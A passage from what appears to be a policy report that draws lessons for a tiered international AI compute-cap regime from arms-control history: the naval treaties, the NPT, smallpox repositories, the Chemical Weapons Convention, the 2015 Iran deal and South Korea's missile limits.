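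Leaving also made Japan's position worse. American industry was far larger than Japan's, and in 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the navy. A government that cared only about the ratio would have done better to stay. The wider conflict therefore probably did more than the ratio to end the system, though the ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a grievance the public could easily understand. This suggests that states in a tiered AI regime could tolerate an unequal rule for years and then reject it when their aims change.

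### The nuclear bargain

The NPT's upper tier consists of the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

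The treaty entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That count includes North Korea, because the other parties never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Those three, North Korea and the original five are the nine nuclear-armed states.

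North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb. South Africa, by contrast, made six nuclear weapons before ending its programme in 1989 (Lavoy, 2004, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*), and joined the treaty two years later. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union broke up, and sent the warheads on their soil to Russia.

But several members had secret programmes. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In Iraq, inspectors had regularly visited the main nuclear site, but their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and they learned the extent of its enrichment work only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though states may decline to sign it. AI inspectors who visited only declared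 data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones.

Knowledge of how to enrich uranium also leaked. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch supplier to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He thus helped all four countries towards nuclear weapons, which Pakistan and North Korea now have.

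### Forecasts that came out too high

Before the treaty, American leaders expected far more nuclear states than emerged. John F. Kennedy said in an October 1960 debate that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) gives Kennedy's later figures. The table compares the forecasts with the actual number of nuclear states, counting Israel from the late 1960s.

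| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nuclear states by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, February 1963 | 8 new ones possible by 1973 | 2, China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6, or 7 with India, which tested a device in 1974 |

The treaty can't explain the whole difference, because the 1960 forecast had failed by the end of 1964, more than three years before anyone signed the treaty. Kennedy was also warning voters, and part of the forecast concerned what countries would be able to do, whether or not they chose to do it. In a more careful estimate from June 1963, reproduced by The Black Vault, the CIA judged that eight countries besides France had the means to build a nuclear force within ten years, but that only China had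 started. The CIA expected political and military motives to matter more than wealth or skill.

A second American estimate, in 1985, supports that view. As Lavoy summarises it, governments had weaker reasons to want the bomb than analysts had once thought. The treaty also made the bomb harder to get, and both superpowers pressed their allies and customers not to seek it. West Germany and Japan, both on McNamara's list, could rely on American weapons to defend them. The treaty clearly contributed to the low number, but nobody can say how much.

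McNamara also expected many more countries to follow after 1973, because the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five. If AI methods improve tenfold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by the same factor in four to eight months.

### Nuclear latency

A country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. The NPT permits a good deal of latency, because enriching uranium and extracting plutonium are legal for peaceful purposes under inspection. Before the treaty existed, American analysts predicted in the 1963 estimate that India, Japan and a few others would continue their peaceful programmes, and that some would get far enough to shorten a later weapons programme considerably.

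Uranium enrichment shows why permitted work brings a country so close to a weapon. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant removes about 825 of the other atoms, if it loses none of the 7. To reach 60 per cent it removes another 163, and to go from there to 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, it removes only 4 more. A country that has made fuel for an ordinary power station has therefore done more than half of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

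Japan has gone furthest by the plutonium route without breaking any rule. It has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, under inspection, which is enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms each. Few governments worry about it, because Japan has an American security guarantee and shows little sign of wanting a bomb.

Iran's latency causes far more alarm than Japan's. Iranian law allows enrichment to 60 per cent, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, although Iran denies wanting weapons. The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment (a separate deal with Iran did, as the next section explains). Iran is a less clear-cut case than Japan because the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection duties in June 2025. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem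 Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

A capped developer would have similar latency in its chips, its staff and a finished model just under the cap. It would also be closer to the forbidden result than Japan is to a bomb, because it would only have to let its training run continue. Japan would still have to design, build and perhaps test a weapon, which is different work from running a power programme.

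### Leaving with the technology

Any party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea, which had joined in 1985, gave notice in March 1993 after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium figures. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal itself, and acted only after North Korea tested missiles and then, in October 2006, a nuclear bomb.

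A state can therefore build up civilian technology as a member and keep it after it withdraws. A member of an AI treaty could do the same with AI chips, unless the treaty required their return or inspectors could disable them.

Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. By November 2026 members of its parliament had drafted withdrawal bills but were waiting for Iran's leaders to decide, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The United States and Israel had attacked its inspected nuclear sites, so Iran can argue that membership did not protect it. Ukraine has a related complaint. When it gave up its warheads in 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia has since invaded it twice. Governments that remember Ukraine would want more than the promise in Forethought's plan to respect their sovereignty.

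### The promise to disarm

The five nuclear-weapon states have kept their half of the bargain badly. A committee advising President Johnson warned, in the US State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, that other states were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. They did continue it, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature to about 70,000 in 1986. The total then fell to 12,241 by January 2025, of which Russia and the United States hold 90 per cent, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026, and some states are adding weapons again.

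The committee's warning has not come true so far. Nearly all the other states have gone without nuclear weapons for more than half a century, which suggests that most of them stay in the treaty for reasons other than the promise of disarmament. But they resent the broken promise. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

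Resentment also shows at the conferences that review the NPT about every five years. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft to the delegates because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

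Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear-weapon states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The changes to the draft partly support Chatham House's view. By the last version, negotiators had removed passages on the urgency of disarmament, on no first use of nuclear weapons and on a successor to the expired US-Russian treaty. But the United States said it was ready to accept that weaker text, so the quarrel over Iran probably decided the outcome.

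The members' legal obligations continue regardless, and the next conference is not until 2031. The NPT can survive such a deadlock because its main rule, that most members may not acquire nuclear weapons, does not need updating as technology improves. A compute cap would. If methods improved tenfold a year and nobody could change the cap for five years, it would end up allowing 100,000 times the intended effective compute.

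### Rivals in the upper tier

Both treaties differ from a joint lab mainly because their upper tier consisted of rival states, each with its own ships or warheads. Each nuclear power kept its weapons partly out of fear of the others, which helps explain the poor record on disarmament. A joint lab without such rivals could keep a promise to pause more easily than the United States or the Soviet Union could keep a promise to disarm.

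Rivalry between the nuclear superpowers also gave weaker states some protection, because a country that feared Soviet weapons could depend on American ones to deter an attack. A tiered AI regime would have no second frontier lab, so a member that distrusted the joint lab would have to rely on its votes, its off-switch or its own efforts to catch up.

The United States once tried to share part of the upper tier. Lavoy describes how Kennedy promoted a nuclear force that NATO allies would run jointly, hoping that West Germany and others would then not want their own. American officials also hoped that Britain and France might one day put their weapons under a European authority. Neither happened. The Soviet Union objected strongly to any German share in nuclear weapons, and the superpowers agreed on the NPT only after the United States had dropped the joint force. The allies accepted a consultative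 committee instead. This suggests that some states will settle for consultation and a security guarantee without owning a share of the weapons, though these allies already trusted the country that held them.

Rivals also struggle to enforce a limit together. In 1963, when China was close to building a bomb, some American officials wanted to attack its nuclear sites jointly with the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the idea, and the White House chose diplomacy, partly because it knew too little about the sites and feared a wider war. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Members of a joint lab would at least share an interest in stopping a violator, but they would have the same reasons to hesitate before attacking a large country.

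## Limits on what ordinary parties may do: chemicals, smallpox, enrichment and missiles

The naval and nuclear treaties gave different rights to named countries. Four other agreements, each limiting one material or one kind of weapon, are relevant to particular parts of a tiered AI regime. The smallpox agreement has an exclusive upper tier. The Chemical Weapons Convention varies its inspections with quantity, and the 2015 deal with Iran used a cap to lengthen breakout time. The United States repeatedly raised a cap on South Korea's missiles and eventually dropped it.

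### Smallpox: an exclusive upper tier

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and a laboratory accident in Britain caused the last known infections a year later. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, four laboratories still held the virus in 1981, and by 1984 only two did, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a laboratory in Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

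The smallpox arrangement is the closest existing one to a joint lab's monopoly, though two governments run the laboratories that hold the live virus and the World Health Organization (WHO) only supervises them. A WHO committee oversees all research on the live virus and the release of its DNA to other scientists. Under recommendations from 1994, no other laboratory could hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome at once or pass fragments to anyone else, which stopped laboratories from pooling their shares. WHO has since updated its rules on the DNA, according to its *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017).

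WHO inspectors visit each repository about every two years. Two people from the Russian repository observed the 2017 inspection in Atlanta, partly to ensure that it was impartial (WHO 2018). The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the inspectors could enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they saw no practical work. At the latest Atlanta inspection, in spring 2026, WHO found nothing that needed immediate correction. A visit every two years may be enough for a collection of frozen samples, but a joint AI lab could train several generations of models in that time.

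The inspections cover only the two official sites. In 2014 live virus was found at the US National Institutes of Health in glass ampoules that had been forgotten in a refrigerator for more than 60 years, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the Soviet Union, one of the authorised holders, had secretly prepared smallpox as a weapon. If he was right, a government in the upper tier broke the rules while its official repository appeared to be in order. Inspectors of a joint AI lab would therefore also need to know what its host governments were doing elsewhere.

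### What the horsepox synthesis changed

In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox virus while working on a safer smallpox vaccine, according to *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017). Horsepox does not infect people but is closely related to the smallpox virus. Inglesby argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* (2018) that the published account made it easier to recreate smallpox without access to the two repositories. Some virologists did not consider the paper a major advance. But a group of experts had already warned in WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) that destroying the official stocks would no longer be irrevocable.

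The two laboratories still hold the only authorised stocks of smallpox, but their legal monopoly protects the public less than it did in 1984, because guarding the stocks only stops people who can't make the virus themselves. A joint AI lab would face the same problem if someone published a method that let a legal training run produce a forbidden capability.

The scientist who led the horsepox work sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but Inglesby notes that the committee heard about the work only after it was finished. The university's safety officers had approved the experiment, but Inglesby worried mainly about the information in the paper, which could do harm far from the university even without an accident there. The CDC said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary. A joint lab that refuses reasonable requests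 may give outsiders a reason to recreate what it has.

The upper tier has also lasted much longer than planned. A WHO committee decided in 1986 that the stocks should be destroyed, but governments have repeatedly postponed this to allow more research. Some of that research has been useful. WHO's 2025 progress report lists two approved antiviral drugs, records member states' view that the work helped in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease, and recommends developing more antivirals. A joint AI lab set up for a few years could become permanent in the same way, with states using each useful result to justify another project.

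Two repositories have kept their monopoly on smallpox probably mainly because few people want the virus. No company can build a business on it, and most governments gain nothing by keeping it. Models above an AI cap would be worth a great deal to companies and governments, so the smallpox case is weak evidence that an AI monopoly would last.

### Chemical weapons: more inspection for larger quantities

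The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone, with no exclusive upper tier. It still lets states make small amounts of the same chemicals for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. For the most dangerous chemicals, listed in Schedule 1, a state may never have more than one tonne in total for these purposes or acquire more than one tonne in a year, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The table shows how the rules change with the amount produced.

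| Yearly production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted use and place | Declarations | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g per laboratory | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | None | None |
| 100 g to 10 kg per facility | The same uses, at facilities the state has approved | 180 days before opening, then a yearly report and forecast | Visits and on-site instruments |
| Up to 10 kg | Protection, at one extra facility | The same | The same |
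| More, within the national tonne | Any permitted use, at a single small-scale facility | The same, with a full inventory of equipment | The same, plus a check on the size of the vessels |

Inspectors at the single small-scale facility mainly check that the total stays within a tonne. At the other facilities, they check whether the amount fits the declared purpose and whether any of it has gone elsewhere. The convention also bars the small-scale facility from using reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or production lines set up to run continuously, so a government that decided to cheat there could not quickly make a large stock. The limits on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* would slow cheating in AI in the same way.

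The exemption for small laboratories would be hard to exploit on a large scale, since it would take ten thousand of them, each making 100 grams, to produce a tonne. An equivalent AI exemption would be much easier to exploit, because about 50 clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year under the earlier assumptions. An AI regime would therefore have to monitor its smallest legal users more closely than the convention does.

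Yearly reports would also be too slow. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete more than 120 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP between annual declarations. The draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires a report before every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer may go ahead if the agency does not answer within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. This rule keeps developers from waiting indefinitely, but if the agency is overworked, runs may go ahead without anyone having examined them.

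States have had to adjust the convention's rules in both directions. Both governments must normally give 30 days' notice before one sends a Schedule 1 chemical to the other. As the text in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records, a change that took effect in 1999 added a paragraph to the rules on transfers. It lets medical laboratories receive up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnosis, without the wait. (The OPCW is the organisation that enforces the convention.)

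Adding chemicals took longer. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that was not on Schedule 1. States agreed to add such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. OPCW (2020) explained that the existing declaration rules would apply to them. The attack was already illegal, because the convention bans any poison intended as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could also ban models intended for certain purposes, but inspectors would find it harder to prove what a developer intended for a general-purpose model.

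By July 2023, the convention's members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention's worst failures involved undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. Graded inspections at declared facilities could not have prevented those attacks.

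### Iran: a cap chosen to buy a year

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment and stockpile. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for power-station fuel but far below the 90 per cent usual for weapons. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, and enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

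American officials estimated that these limits would raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout here means making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. A simplified version of the calculation is

breakout time in years = separative work needed / (centrifuges × yearly work of each)

Separative work measures the effort of sorting uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. The table assumes that a bomb needs 28 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, that the plant's waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and that each centrifuge does 0.9 units of separative work a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges enriching uranium and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium to start from.

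| Limits in force | Work still needed | Work done per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 units | 9,000 units | 2.5 months |
| Centrifuges only | 1,900 units | 4,550 units | 5 months |
| Stockpile only | 4,400 units | 9,000 units | 6 months |
| Both | 4,400 units | 4,550 units | Nearly 12 months |

Neither limit would have produced a year's delay by itself. The 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment also mattered, because if the 300 kilograms had been enriched to 20 per cent, most of the work would already have been done, and the same centrifuges could have finished it in about six weeks. In a tiered AI regime, chips correspond roughly to the centrifuges, and already trained models to the stockpile. States that limited chips but let developers continue training their old models would apply only half of the Iranian formula.

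The limit on the number of centrifuges was to last ten years, until January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile fifteen years, until 2031. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium ore for twenty-five. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, because Iran would have much better centrifuges by then. Centrifuges that did five times as much work would cut the twelve-month breakout time to ten weeks. The deal therefore also restricted research on advanced centrifuges in its early years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict AI research for the same reason.

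President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then exceeded both the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019. Its enrichment reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

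In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. By November 2026 Iranian politicians were considering leaving the NPT.

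Iran had accepted the cap in exchange for sanctions relief, so it had little to lose by breaking the limits once the United States withdrew that relief. Capped states in an AI regime could likewise lose their reason to comply if their access to chips or to the joint lab's models depended on one government. Critics of the deal argued that it would have failed anyway as its limits expired. Nobody can test that now, but the deal did give other states the time it was meant to provide for as long as both sides kept to it.

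### South Korea: a cap that only went up

In 1979 South Korea agreed to build no ballistic missile with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms, in return for US help developing missiles. These guidelines were revised four times and were still classified when the two governments ended them in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*.

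The first increase, to 300 kilometres, came in 2001, though Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* dates it to 1997. It brought South Korea into line with the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which suppliers restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*, Washington demanded during the talks to inspect missile factories, to receive information before each stage of work, including research, and to ban research on anything that could fly beyond 300 kilometres.

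North Korea's weapons drove the next changes. Davenport, in *South Korea Extends Missile Range*, reports that both governments justified the 2012 increase to 800 kilometres by the growing threat from the North's missiles. Kyunghyang Shinmun explained that this was the distance from Busan, in the far south, to North Korea's north-eastern corner. Domestic politics may have helped too. Arms Control Wonk's *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (2012) pointed out that it was an election year in South Korea and that the outcome pleased the ruling party. Missiles with a shorter range could carry a heavier warhead. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in 2017, the two governments dropped the payload limit, and in 2020 they allowed solid-fuel rockets for space launches.

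The North Korean threat explains the final step less well. *Ending Seoul's missile cap has regional implications* (2021) observed that South Korea could already hit any target in the North, so longer-range missiles would be for targets elsewhere. It added that such missiles would make South Korea a more useful ally against China. By 2021 the United States had also lost most of its original leverage, because South Korea no longer needed American help to build missiles.

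The cap applied to ballistic missiles and did not stop South Korea from also developing a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres. Still, the guidelines kept its ballistic missiles from reaching all of North Korea for 33 years, longer than a fixed compute cap is likely to last.

None of these increases was based on evidence that longer-range missiles had become safer. An AI cap could likewise rise because of a rival's training runs outside the regime, regardless of the joint lab's safety test results.

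### What held, what failed and why

| Case | What happened | Main cause | Would it also affect an AI cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Held: only two official holders since 1984 | Little demand for the virus | No, frontier models are valuable |
| Smallpox | Failed: possession became less decisive | Published methods | Yes, and probably faster |
| Chemical weapons | Held: states destroyed all declared stocks | Inspectors could count a fixed quantity of material | Partly; FLOP can be counted, but each one buys more capability every year |
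| Chemical weapons | Failed: attacks by a member state | Undeclared weapons | Yes, through hidden chips |
| Iran | Held until 2019: breakout time of about a year | Limits on both stockpile and centrifuges, in return for sanctions relief | Yes, if states limit both chips and existing models and keep their promises |
| Iran | Failed: enrichment to 60 per cent | One government withdrew the benefits | Yes, if chips or access depend on one government |
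| South Korea | Held: some limit for 42 years | American technology and protection | Partly, for states that need the lab's chips or models |
| South Korea | Failed: repeated increases, then abolition | An armed rival outside the agreement, and later a shared interest in countering China | Yes, if a major state stays outside |
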